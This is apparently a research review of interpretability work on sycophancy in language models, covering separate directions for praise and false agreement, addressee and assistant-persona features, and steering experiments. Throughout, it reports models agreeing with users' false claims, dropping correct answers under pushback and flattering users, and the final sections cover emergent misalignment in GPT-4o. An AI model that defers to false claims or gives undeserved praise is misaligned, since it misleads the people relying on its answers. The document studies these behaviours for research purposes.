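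For each behaviour and layer, the researchers built a contrastive direction from the residual stream at the end of the response. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, and by layer 25 their cosine similarity had fallen to about 0.07. It rose somewhat from layer 30 onward. The praise direction's cosine similarity with each agreement direction stayed below 0.2 at every layer. The researchers found the same pattern in four other models, including Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

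The main steering experiments used three models and added a multiple of one direction at one layer at a time. The figures below are changes in percentage points, averaged across all layers.

| Model | Direction | Change in the targeted behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
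| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Praise and agreement separate cleanly in the two Qwen models, but less cleanly in Llama. In Llama, steering along the praise direction changed one of the agreement behaviours by 7.9 points on average, more than steering along the sycophantic agreement direction changed its own target. The effect on praise was also much stronger in Llama, so weaker steering might have had a smaller side effect on agreement.

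A harder test used 2,451 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what lies underneath Denver Airport. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. Strong steering along the sycophantic agreement direction raised this rate to 52.7%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 45.3%. Steering along the praise vector in either direction changed the rate by no more than 0.2 points. The agreement effects are small, but they fit the pattern from the simpler questions.

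A weakness of the praise half of the experiment is that it did not count compliments in ordinary replies. Vennemeyer and colleagues instead made the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, which a classifier rated as negative, neutral or positive. The result therefore concerns whether the model describes the user favourably when it has to describe them. It does not show whether the same direction makes a model overrate a weak essay, and the group acknowledges that it had no realistic benchmark for praise.

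### A signal for agreement or for error

Sycophantic and genuine agreement may be separable because the model tracks which statements are true, which is a simpler explanation than two kinds of agreement. In both cases the model repeats the user's answer, and the only systematic difference is that the answer is false in the sycophantic case. A model that tracks truth would produce two separable groups of activations even if it agreed for the same reason each time. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

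*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides some evidence that models detect users' errors. Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve open models by how much their output differed between users' wrong and correct claims, then by how much it differed between false and true statements with no user involved. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, agreement with users' false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to carry an error signal that the model needs in order to disagree with the user.

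*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) objects that this method probably finds heads that track truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, because it compares correct opinions with incorrect ones. The objection seems right, and it also applies to any "sycophancy direction" that researchers build by comparing agreement with false claims to agreement with true ones.

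A direction built from a different contrast can instead affect agreement of every kind. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a contrastive direction built from casually worded prompts. Steering with it reduced agreement with correct statements of hard facts by only 3% on casually worded prompts, but by 30% on neutrally worded ones. Testing only casual prompts would have missed most of this effect.

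Mixed directions also explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a single behaviour. Suppose the praise direction is $(1, 0)$ and the agreement direction is $(0, 1)$. If the sycophantic examples contain both praise and agreement and the honest examples contain neither, the contrastive direction is $(1, 1)$, and adding it increases both. A vector that changes both behaviours is therefore poor evidence that they share a cause.

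### Agreement about facts and about opinions

Agreement can also be divided by subject. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion. In each test conversation, a user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, and the assistant corrected the claim or took a neutral position. The user then replied with a stock phrase such as "No, that's not right." For each model, the researchers collected 500 examples of giving in and 500 of holding firm on facts, and the same numbers on opinions.

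They built contrastive directions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations. The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is chance. The steering figures are the largest changes in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points.

| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
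| Cosine of factual and opinion directions | +0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual sycophancy, steered with the factual direction | 68 | 22 |
| Factual sycophancy, steered with the opinion direction | 64 | 11 |
| Opinion sycophancy, steered with the opinion direction | 80 | 59 |
| Opinion sycophancy, steered with the factual direction | 82 | 19 |
| Factual probe on factual / opinion replies | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
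| Opinion probe on opinion / factual replies | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |

The two directions are practically interchangeable in Gemma, but in Llama each works much better on its own subtype. Baez and colleagues also controlled Llama better with separate directions. With one combined direction, the lowest rates they reached without damaging the replies were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With two directions at separately chosen strengths, the rates fell to 9% and 7%. Some improvement was likely anyway, because two adjustable strengths allow more settings than one.

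The difference between the models may have several causes. Their developers trained them differently, and they give in on different occasions. Gemma gave in on 74% of facts and 26% of opinions, while Llama gave in on 34% and 44%. Gemma may also have learned a general habit of apologising when contradicted. In sample replies, it tells a user who is wrong about the Nile, "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", and a critic of museums, "You're right to push back." A classifier given only the words of Gemma's replies did almost as well as the probes, with an AUC of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, so part of what the two Gemma directions share may be a stock apology.

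The choice of layer may matter too. The researchers measured the cosine at layer 18 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama, where steering worked best. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between two kinds of agreement fell from 0.99 to 0.07 across layers, so a cosine measured at one layer per model may reflect where a model separates two behaviours rather than whether it does. Noise is another possible explanation, because random error in a direction pulls its cosine with any other direction towards zero. Llama's factual direction was weak even on factual sycophancy, and the researchers suspect that accidental features of the data affected it.

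The results depend on the examples as much as on the model. Pandey also built a direction for agreement on contested opinions and found it almost perpendicular to the factual sycophancy direction in every model tested, with a cosine between −0.14 and 0.14. This need not contradict the Gemma result, because the two studies measured different things. Pandey recorded activations before the model replied and compared wrong claims with correct ones, while Baez and colleagues recorded them after the reply and compared giving in with holding firm. A model could detect a factual error and an unwelcome opinion in quite different ways and still give in to both with the same apology.

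### Features chosen by their labels

The experiments described so far used contrastive directions. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning, includes a small SAE analysis in an appendix. The researchers asked six models questions with and without an answer suggested by the user or an authority, and compared direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. When Qwen2.5-7B had originally been right, it switched to the user's wrong answer 38% of the time without reasoning and 8% of the time with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 8% to 17% with reasoning.

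To study what happened inside three open models as they reasoned, the researchers searched Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features with automatically written descriptions, for the word "sycophantic" and took the 50 closest matches for each model. They chose 50 cases in which reasoning led the model to abandon the suggested answer and 50 in which the model ended up with the suggested answer despite reasoning. They cut each chain of reasoning into 100 equal segments, added up each feature's activation within a segment, and averaged over the cases. In the corrected cases, the features were active early, but their activation dropped sharply in the first half of the reasoning. In the other cases, their activation fell only partly or increased.

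Many of the features' labels suggest that they don't represent sycophancy. The published list for Llama includes "receiving compliments" and "sarcastic opinions", but also "Democratic", "presidential", "tragic" and the word fragment "icial". Four features are labelled "respect". Qwen's list has "people pleasing" and "insincerity or flattery" as well as "politics" and "fierce", and two of Gemma's features concern sports or celebrity fans. A search by description returns the nearest matches even if the SAE has no good one.

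Another problem is that the researchers normalised each feature separately when drawing the curves, which removes its absolute size. A feature that falls from 10 to 1 produces the same curve as one that falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and both count equally in the total. With only 50 cases in each group, a few unusual chains of reasoning could also shape the average. The appendix has no comparison with randomly chosen features, which might fade in the same way as the text moves from the user's suggestion to calculation. The researchers did not clamp any features. Feng and colleagues call the analysis illustrative and say it is not independent evidence.

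Another problem is that the cases are about agreement, since the model either adopts the suggested answer or does not, while several of the more relevant feature labels are about flattery. If praise and agreement have separate directions, flattery features are the wrong ones to follow here. At most, the curves suggest a link worth testing by clamping the flattery features during the reasoning and counting how often the final answer changes.

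### Hard cases

Vennemeyer and colleagues did not try to separate flattery from deserved praise, such as a teacher's praise for an excellent essay, because praise has no correct answer to check against. Instead, they made all the praise in their data excessive by having the user claim to be a mathematics professor at Caltech and then ask for the value of 18 − 12. Their praise direction may therefore represent praise of any kind.

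The group took up this problem in a follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026). It treats praise as sycophantic only to the extent that it exceeds what the situation warrants:

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\; P - W)$$

Here $P$ is the amount of praise in the reply, and $W$ is the amount warranted, which rises when the user's contribution is better than one would expect from that person. Warm congratulations for a correct sum are appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. The tested models adjusted their praise only slightly. For GPT-5.4, warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the situations that warranted least to 8.12 in those that warranted most, but actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. A model may represent how much praise is warranted without acting on it, but this behaviour gives little reason to assume that its praise feature distinguishes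 warranted praise from excessive praise.

If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model might reply that this is a smart guess but the capital is Canberra. The reply contains praise but no agreement, so separate directions can describe it as high on praise and low on agreement. A single sycophancy direction would give it only one score, and a high score would penalise a correct answer for its tone. Other kinds of warmth are harder to classify. In the data of Baez and colleagues, Gemma responded to one user's pushback with "Okay, I understand you disagree. It's good to question and explore beliefs!" This reply is labelled non-sycophantic because the model did not retract its correction, although it did not defend it either.

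**Agreement with a true claim for the wrong reason.** A user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees only because the user said so. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* defines this as genuine agreement. Its knowledge filter ensures that the model could have given the answer alone, but not that it agreed because it knew the answer. A direction that separates true from false agreement would also miss the fault, since the claim is true. Detecting the fault requires changing the claim. If the model agrees just as readily when the user says Sydney, its agreement about Canberra is little evidence that it relied on its knowledge.

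### Reading a praise feature as a sycophancy feature

These results make it risky to treat a praise feature as a general measure of sycophancy. Praise and agreement could have separate directions in Sonnet, since the missing correction may have been a side effect of the compliments, or Sonnet's feature may mix the two. Anthropic could test this by building a contrastive direction for false agreement at the same layer and measuring its cosine similarity with the feature.

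Until someone does this, it is safer to assume that a monitor based on the feature would miss false agreement that contains no flattery. A model's false assurance that a user's savings will last the year doesn't flatter the user, so the feature may well stay inactive. The monitor might also flag deserved praise.

Suppressing a praise feature may likewise leave false agreement in place, and a general sycophancy score could hide this. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes replies graded into seven levels of sycophancy, which a language model also rated from 0 to 4 on separate qualities. Overt flattery rose from 0 at the lowest level to 4 at the highest, by more than 0.8 points per level on average, while conformity to the user's beliefs rose by only 0.15 points per level. If a developer clamped a praise feature to zero and judged the result on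 such a scale, the score could fall a long way even if the model still endorsed false claims. The developer would need to count compliments and false agreement separately.

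## Features that register a user being addressed

Praise and agreement may have separate directions and still share a source in an earlier layer. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) propose one such source, the model's recognition that it is talking to someone. In their account, features that register an addressee come earlier in the computation than sycophancy and help cause it. Adding these features made two instruction-tuned models more sycophantic, but the effects were much less consistent in the base models, which have no chat training. It is less certain that ordinary sycophancy depends on these features, or that they represent an addressee and not just the style of a conversation.

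### Three signs of an addressee

A base model continues whatever text comes before. Developers turn it into a chat model by post-training it. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies, and then use preference optimisation, which makes it more likely to write the kind of reply that human or automated judges preferred.

Sun and colleagues describe the change using the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term "addressivity", the quality of being addressed to someone. For Bakhtin, an utterance has an author and an addressee, unlike a sentence on its own. Post-training gives the model's output an addressee and rewards the model for following that person's instructions and satisfying their preferences. The hypothesis is that the model comes to link having an addressee with pleasing one, so that recognising an addressee leads it to please that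 person.

The researchers looked for features that respond to three cues. The template cue is the chat format, with its markers for the user's and model's turns. The context cue is an instruction that sets up a conversation, such as "Respond to what the user says" rather than "Continue the following text". The pronoun cue is the difference between "I think the answer is B" and "My friend thinks the answer is B".

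There was already behavioural evidence for the pronoun cue. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with somebody's wrong answer. The models agreed with the wrong answer more often when it was introduced with "I believe" than with "they believe", by 13.6% on average, while the user's claimed expertise made little difference. However, the model is answering the user in both cases, so the pronoun cue marks whose opinion is being given more than whether there is an addressee.

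### Finding the features

For each cue, Sun's group wrote two versions of each input, one with the cue and one without it, using 500 texts from each of four collections of dialogues, trivia questions and task requests. They let the model respond and averaged each SAE feature's activation over the tokens of the response. They then subtracted the averages as for a contrastive direction, but one feature at a time, so $\Delta_j$ is feature $j$'s average activation with the cue minus its average without it. The feature with the highest $\Delta_j$ became the positive feature for that cue, and the one with the lowest became the negative feature. The negative feature is more active when the cue is missing, so steering with it adds a different direction rather than subtracting the positive one.

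For the context and pronoun cues, the researchers kept only examples in which the model behaved as intended. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response answered someone or continued the text, and its judgments correlated at 0.76 with those of human annotators. When the researchers repeated the search with differently worded cues, they found the same 16 context and pronoun features.

They also checked whether the features had anything to do with recognising addressees. The test used chat logs from a technical support channel with four participants, and the model had to say whom the next message was for. The researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write along a chosen direction $d$ of length 1. Any vector $v$ that a component would have added to the residual stream became

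$$v' = v - (v \cdot d)\, d$$

Accuracy fell in most cases after the change. Before it, the base and tuned models were about equally good at the task, which suggests that models learn to recognise addressees in pretraining. This fits the hypothesis, because post-training would then only have to link recognising addressees with pleasing them.

The check is less specific than it seems. For each cue, the group chose the layer whose direction caused the largest drop when removed, and this rule also favours directions whose removal damages the model generally. The group excluded a few cases in which the output became incoherent, but reported no test with random directions, which would show how much removing any direction lowers accuracy. The appendix also lists the pronoun cue at layer 9 of base Gemma among the exclusions, but then gives layer 9 as the final choice.

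### Steering base and tuned models

The experiments used Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The researchers steered by fixed addition at every token and measured sycophancy in three ways:

- On multiple-choice questions, they objected to the model's answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?") and counted how often it dropped a correct answer for a wrong one.
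- *ELEPHANT* (2025) measures social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. Its AITA set consists of Reddit posts whose authors ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users had decided that they were. A language model judges whether each reply validates the poster's feelings, avoids clear guidance or accepts the poster's framing.
- In a debate test from *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), the user keeps disagreeing, and the scores are how soon the model abandons its assigned position and how often it switches.

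These tests gave ten measures for each of six features, or 60 comparisons per tuned model. The base models had only 32 comparisons each because they have no template features and cannot do the debates. Effects were statistically significant and in the intended direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for tuned Gemma, 54 of 60 for tuned Llama, 0 of 32 for base Gemma, and 4 of 32 for base Llama. Tuned Llama's total counts some results twice because its positive template and pronoun features are the same feature.

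The context features generally had the strongest effects:

| Model | Measure | No steering | Positive feature | Negative feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma base | Correct answers dropped | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Gemma base | AITA validation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemma tuned | Correct answers dropped | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Gemma tuned | AITA validation | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Llama base | Correct answers dropped | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
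| Llama base | AITA validation | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Llama tuned | Correct answers dropped | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Llama tuned | AITA validation | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

The AITA scores are the model's validation rate minus the rate among human replies to the same posts. Tuned Gemma scored 0.50, so it validated posters 50 percentage points more often than people did. The score rose to 0.81 with the positive context feature and fell to 0.41 with the negative one. The human rate is the same in each case, so on 2,000 posts these changes amount to roughly 600 more validating replies with the positive feature and 180 fewer with the negative one. The model can't validate more than 100% of posters, so a score of 0.81 means that people validated at most 19%.

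One result for base Llama doesn't fit the hypothesis well. Its negative context feature cut the share of dropped answers from 48% to 29%, a larger reduction than any feature achieved in a tuned model, so the base models are not entirely unresponsive.

The comparison between base and tuned models also depends on how strongly the researchers steered each model. Adding $\alpha$ times a feature's direction has the same effect on the residual stream as raising the feature's activation by $\alpha$, so we can compare $\alpha$ with $\Delta_j$, the change in activation that the cue caused. For the positive context feature in tuned Gemma, $\Delta_j$ was 1.9 and $\alpha$ was 70, about 36 times as much. The ratio was about 6 in tuned Llama, 3 in base Gemma and one third in base Llama.

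Sun and colleagues used 100 examples from the evaluation data to choose each steering strength, picking the one with the largest effect that kept accuracy on the multiple-choice questions within 5% of its normal level. Tuned Gemma's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 66.6%, just within the limit if it is measured in percentage points. Base Gemma's fell by only a quarter of a point. Sun and colleagues may have tried stronger steering on the base models and found no greater effect, but they did not publish those results.

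### Random features and side effects

Strong steering with any feature can disturb a model, so the researchers also steered the tuned models with random features at the same layers and strengths. The results support attributing the increases in sycophancy to the context feature. At a strength of 70, that feature raised tuned Gemma's AITA validation to 0.81, while random features gave 0.47 on average. The share of dropped answers was 0.76 with random features and 0.85 with the context feature.

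Some of the decreases are harder to tell from chance. In tuned Gemma, the negative pronoun feature reduced dropped answers from 75% to 73%, but random features at the same strength reduced them to 72%. The score for accepting an AITA poster's framing was 0.24 without steering, 0.14 with the negative context feature, and 0.17 with random features. The group ran the random features on only 100 examples per test and compared them mostly with baselines from the full data, so those 100 examples may have had a lower baseline. Running the unsteered model on the same examples would show whether they did.

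To check for side effects, the researchers ran two standard tests of chat quality on the models steered with negative features. With the negative context feature, tuned Gemma's score rose from 49.0 to 49.5 on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, and fell from 7.18 to 7.08 on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations. The reduction in sycophancy therefore did not come from a general loss of ability. The researchers did not run these tests with the positive features, which included the strongest steering in tuned Gemma.

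### From the addressee feature to a sycophancy feature

The base and tuned versions of each model had different SAEs and therefore different features. To compare the versions directly, Sun's group next steered both with the same context feature, taken from the base model's SAE. This is a form of model diffing, which compares a model's internal activity before and after a stage of training. OpenAI researchers had already used model diffing on GPT-4o.

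They turned the tests into questions with two possible answers. In one, the user stated a wrong answer and asked, "Am I right?", so "Yes" was sycophantic. In the other, the model had to say whether an AITA poster was at fault, and clearing the poster was sycophantic. They then looked for a sycophancy feature, one that was more active on sycophantic answers than on honest ones, and measured what happened to it when they set the addressee feature to zero:

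$$\text{suppression} = \frac{A - A_{\text{ablated}}}{A}$$

Here $A$ is the sycophancy feature's average activation. If it drops from 2 to 0.5, suppression is 75%. A negative figure means the feature became more active.

| Model | AITA: change in sycophantic answers (points) | AITA: suppression | Multiple choice: change in sycophantic answers (points) | Multiple choice: suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
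| Gemma base | +0.5 | 9% | +2.5 | −197% |
| Gemma tuned | +7.8 | 74% | +36.4 | −11% |
| Llama base | +19.8 | 64% | 0.0 | −6% |
| Llama tuned | +36.8 | 100% | +0.4 | 98% |

On AITA, both effects are stronger in the tuned models, as the hypothesis predicts. Base Llama also shows a substantial effect, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing link.

On the multiple-choice questions, removing the addressee feature from Gemma had the opposite effect, making the sycophancy feature 11% more active in the tuned model and nearly tripling its activation in the base model. Sun and colleagues treat this as support for their account because the increase was smaller after post-training. That reading is generous, because if the addressee feature normally drove the sycophancy feature, removing it should have reduced the activation. Steering with the addressee feature still made tuned Gemma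 say "Yes" far more often, so it must have acted through some other mechanism. Tuned Llama shows the opposite mismatch, with the sycophancy feature almost completely suppressed but the answers hardly changed.

The sycophancy feature may be little more than a feature for the answer. The group picked it by comparing "Yes" with "No" and the two AITA verdicts, at the position where the model answers. In Llama it comes from the last layer, where the residual stream is about to determine the next word. The group searched only the layers after the addressee feature, so the order of the two features follows from the method. The ablation is the only evidence that the addressee feature affects the sycophancy feature, and the researchers reported no other effect of it. To show that sycophancy normally depends on the addressee feature, they would also need to count how many sycophantic answers disappeared.

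This part of the study also relies on applying a base model's SAE to a tuned model. A LessWrong post, *saes usually transfer between base and chat models*, found that this worked well for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model but failed for an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Sun's group suggests repeating the work with crosscoders, which learn a single set of features for both versions of a model (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*).

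### A model trained to answer John

Chat templates normally call the other party "user". To find out whether sycophancy is tied to that addressee, Sun and colleagues post-trained the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 base models with the name "John" in place of "user". They then tested the models with John and with five names from other cultural backgrounds.

The name made little difference to sycophancy. The larger model dropped 55% of its correct answers when John objected and 54% when the others did, and its AITA validation score was 0.49 for both. The smaller model's later layers attended less to John's name than to the others, but this did not make it more sycophantic towards him.

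The group concludes that the presence of an addressee elicits sycophancy, whoever the addressee is. The experiment supports only the claim that the addressee's identity makes no difference. It can't show that an addressee's presence matters, because every test had somebody in the user's place. The names also differed in culture but not in standing. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models give more weight to an answer attributed to a professor than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. The professor there is a third party, not the addressee, but the result is a reason to vary more than the addressee's name.

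### Sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning

The group also tested the John models after each stage of post-training, which gives evidence about when sycophancy appears. In the larger model, AITA validation rose from 0.04 to 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 0.49 after preference optimisation. Many researchers had blamed preference optimisation for sycophancy, reasoning that people tend to prefer flattering replies.

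The effect on dropped answers was less consistent. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate from 2% to 63% in the smaller model but only from 58% to 59% in the larger one. The gap between the starting rates is odd for two base models from the same family. The base models could hold a conversation only after the researchers showed them samples, so the starting rates may partly reflect how each model handled the format.

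Two other studies support the finding about supervised fine-tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families on three benchmarks and found that sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its level after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised it in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yao and colleagues found that models trained only by supervised fine-tuning gave up correct answers when a user objected without offering a reason, while the base models they could measure mostly kept their correct answers.

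Yao and colleagues also found a form of sycophancy that the addressee hypothesis doesn't explain. If a prompt contains a claim such as "I think the answer is B", base models already shift towards B, so post-training cannot have created this tendency, though it may change its strength. They also found that putting base models into a chat template did not create sycophancy, which fits the view that detecting an addressee isn't enough without post-training. Taking tuned models out of the template did not remove sycophancy, which suggests that the template is not a necessary cue.

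### An addressee or a conversational style

The context features have a more basic ambiguity, because they could represent either the style of conversational replies or the presence of someone to reply to. Sun and colleagues found them by comparing conversational replies with continuations of a text, averaging the activations over the words the model wrote, and either kind of feature would pass that test. Repeating the search with new instructions doesn't help, because the new examples contain the same contrast. The chat-log test gives some reason to think that addressees are involved, but it doesn't control for general damage to the model.

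The difference matters because a conversational style can raise some of the scores by itself. *FIGS* (2026), a work on evaluating sycophancy without penalising empathy, notes that ELEPHANT's validation score counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) adds that judges sometimes counted sympathy for another person in the story as validation of the user. The rise from 0.50 to 0.81 in tuned Gemma could therefore be partly harmless warmth. However, the same feature also made the model drop more correct answers, which warmth does not explain and which is better evidence of sycophancy.

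To separate features for style from features for the addressee, one could have a model write a warm, chatty dialogue between two fictional characters, and then give a user a curt factual answer. The style features should be more active on the dialogue, and the addressee features on the answer.

The group also kept only one positive and one negative feature for each cue. Most of these features are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the researchers concluded that models represent addressees along several directions. Removing one direction may leave the rest in place. The group studied only two model families, both under 10 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether larger models work the same way.

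Another cause of sycophancy is the model's assumption about what the user wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how far a user was seeking validation, emotional support, information and so on. They then trained probes to predict these ratings from Llama's activations and steered along the probes' directions. Strengthening the assumption that a user wanted support or validation generally made replies more validating, and weakening it had the opposite effect. A standard measure of reply quality fell by at most about 10%, compared with more than 50% when they steered directly against sycophancy. The effects on factual sycophancy were weak, and the group cautions that the directions may reflect related features of the language, or that some other internal state may be the real cause. Every prompt in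 this experiment came from someone seeking a reply, yet sycophancy still varied with what the model assumed that person wanted, so the presence of an addressee can't be the whole explanation.

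## Features for the assistant persona

The assistant persona is the helpful AI character that developers train a chat model to play by default. Researchers have found features for it in Claude 3 Sonnet and in OpenAI's GPT-4o, and strengthening one of them made malicious versions of GPT-4o behave well again. The published work on these features doesn't measure sycophancy, though one might expect them to increase flattery because an assistant exists to satisfy the people it helps. The nearest evidence, from contrastive directions, is mixed.

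### Willing, warm or deferential

An "agreeable" assistant may be willing to help, warm in tone, or deferential about facts. If a user asks for a short speech about the first Moon landing and mentions that it happened in 1968, a willing assistant writes the speech. A warm one adds that the event sounds lovely. A deferential one keeps the 1968 date, although the landing was in 1969. These traits can occur in any combination, so a curt reply can still contain a good speech with the wrong date. Deference to a false claim is sycophantic agreement. Warmth becomes sycophantic praise only when it includes undeserved compliments, and willingness to help is not sycophantic.

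Some measures of sycophancy distinguish between willingness, tone and deference. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* lists seven characteristics: overt flattery, submissive language, politeness, over-eagerness, positive sentiment, conformity to the user's beliefs and failure to correct false assumptions. Over-eagerness is excessive willingness, politeness and positive sentiment are matters of tone, and the last two are forms of deference. Yang and colleagues instruct a grading model to define sycophancy as putting the user's approval above "truth and genuine helpfulness". By that definition, a feature that makes a model more useful should lower its sycophancy score and one that makes it more eager to please should raise it, although the label "helpful assistant" would fit either feature.

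### Sonnet's assistant feature

Templeton and colleagues found an assistant feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, number 80091 in their smallest SAE. The texts that activate it most are largely scripts and transcripts, including a job interview, a conversation with a computer game character and remarks by a secretary. One is a line of prose in which somebody hands something to an assistant. The SAE's training text contained no chats with Sonnet, yet the feature activated especially reliably on prompts in Sonnet's chat format. The model may therefore represent its own role partly with a feature for speakers in a dialogue. The researchers speculate that the feature is important for representing the assistant persona.

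The evidence comes from a steering experiment in which researchers asked Sonnet, "Who are you?" Without steering, Sonnet described itself as an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic and listed the subjects it could help with. With the feature clamped to −2 times its maximum, it replied, "I am a person who is here to help you." This is only one reply, but it suggests that the feature has more to do with how the model identifies itself than with its willingness to help.

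One printed reply is weak evidence, and the feature never reaches −2 times its maximum on its own. Clamping the feature to zero would better test what Sonnet loses without it.

The group also looked at which features were active when people asked Sonnet four questions about itself: "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?" They then removed any feature that was also active on a question about the weather. The paper lists twelve of the strongest remaining features. One responds when people say "I'm fine" or give some other positive but insincere answer about how they are. Another responds to service employees doing their jobs. Others concern ghosts and souls, androids, being trapped, fictional characters who realise that they are fictional, and an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity.

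The "I'm fine" and service features are the most suggestive of flattery, because a polite employee who hides what he thinks is a familiar kind of flatterer. However, "I'm fine" is also the standard answer to "How are you doing?", whoever is speaking. The weather question doesn't control for this, because nobody answers it with "I'm fine". If the feature were just as active when two friends greet each other in a novel, we would learn little about the assistant from it.

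Templeton's group urges caution about all of these features. An active feature for dangerous AI doesn't mean that the model has malicious goals, and one for consciousness doesn't mean that it is conscious. A model might use features for emotions while telling a user that it has no emotions. The researchers did not clamp the features in this list, so the features' effect on Sonnet's replies is unknown.

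### The features that bad advice weakens

The work on GPT-4o began with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one narrow topic becomes malicious on unrelated topics. OpenAI researchers had already found features for malicious characters that became more active after such training. In December 2025, Tom Dupré la Tour published *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, an OpenAI study of the features that became less active.

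Dupré la Tour used an SAE with 2 million features, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. He ran a small set of open-ended prompts through the model before and after training it on bad advice, and ranked the features by how far their average activation fell. The feature that fell most is #−1, the next is #−2, and so on. He then tested whether strengthening each of the top 1,000 features made the misaligned models behave well again. He steered by adding a fixed vector at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the median length of the model's activations.

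This addition is large enough to turn an activation of median length by about 22 degrees if the feature's direction is perpendicular to the activation. Like other fixed additions, it can't be compared directly with a multiple of a feature's maximum, such as the −2 times used on Sonnet.

Several features restored good behaviour. The ten strongest were these:

| Feature | Label | Texts that activate it most |
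|---|---|---|
| #−1 | Explanatory content | Instructions and explanations for consumers |
| #−66 | Sad news | Notices of grief and deep remorse |
| #−75 | Quotes in official announcements | Quoted text in news and announcements |
| #−135 | Planning advice | Risk assessment and evidence-based recommendations |
| #−249 | Formal documentation | Legal, financial and regulatory jargon |
| #−278 | Answer in Q&A (b) | New lines and the start of an answer |
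| #−348 | Answer in Q&A (a) | The label that introduces an answer |
| #−505 | Directive advice | Imperatives and strategic recommendations |
| #−860 | Supportive peer advice | Personal anecdotes with tips and encouragement |
| #−950 | Lifestyle advice | Personal views on learning and self-improvement |

Seven of the ten features concern answering questions or giving advice, which is what OpenAI trained GPT-4o to do. The other three, for grief notices, official quotations and regulatory jargon, have little in common with a helpful assistant except a sober tone, but pushing a model towards sober text may be enough to stop it from talking like a villain. The size of a feature's fall was also a poor guide to its effect, since #−950 fell less than 949 others and was still among the ten.

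Feature #−1 seems most likely to represent the assistant. Strengthening it reduced the misalignment score (the share of replies that a grading model judged malicious) to below 1% in all the misaligned models. The share of incoherent replies also stayed below 1%, whereas every other feature that re-aligned the models increased incoherence.

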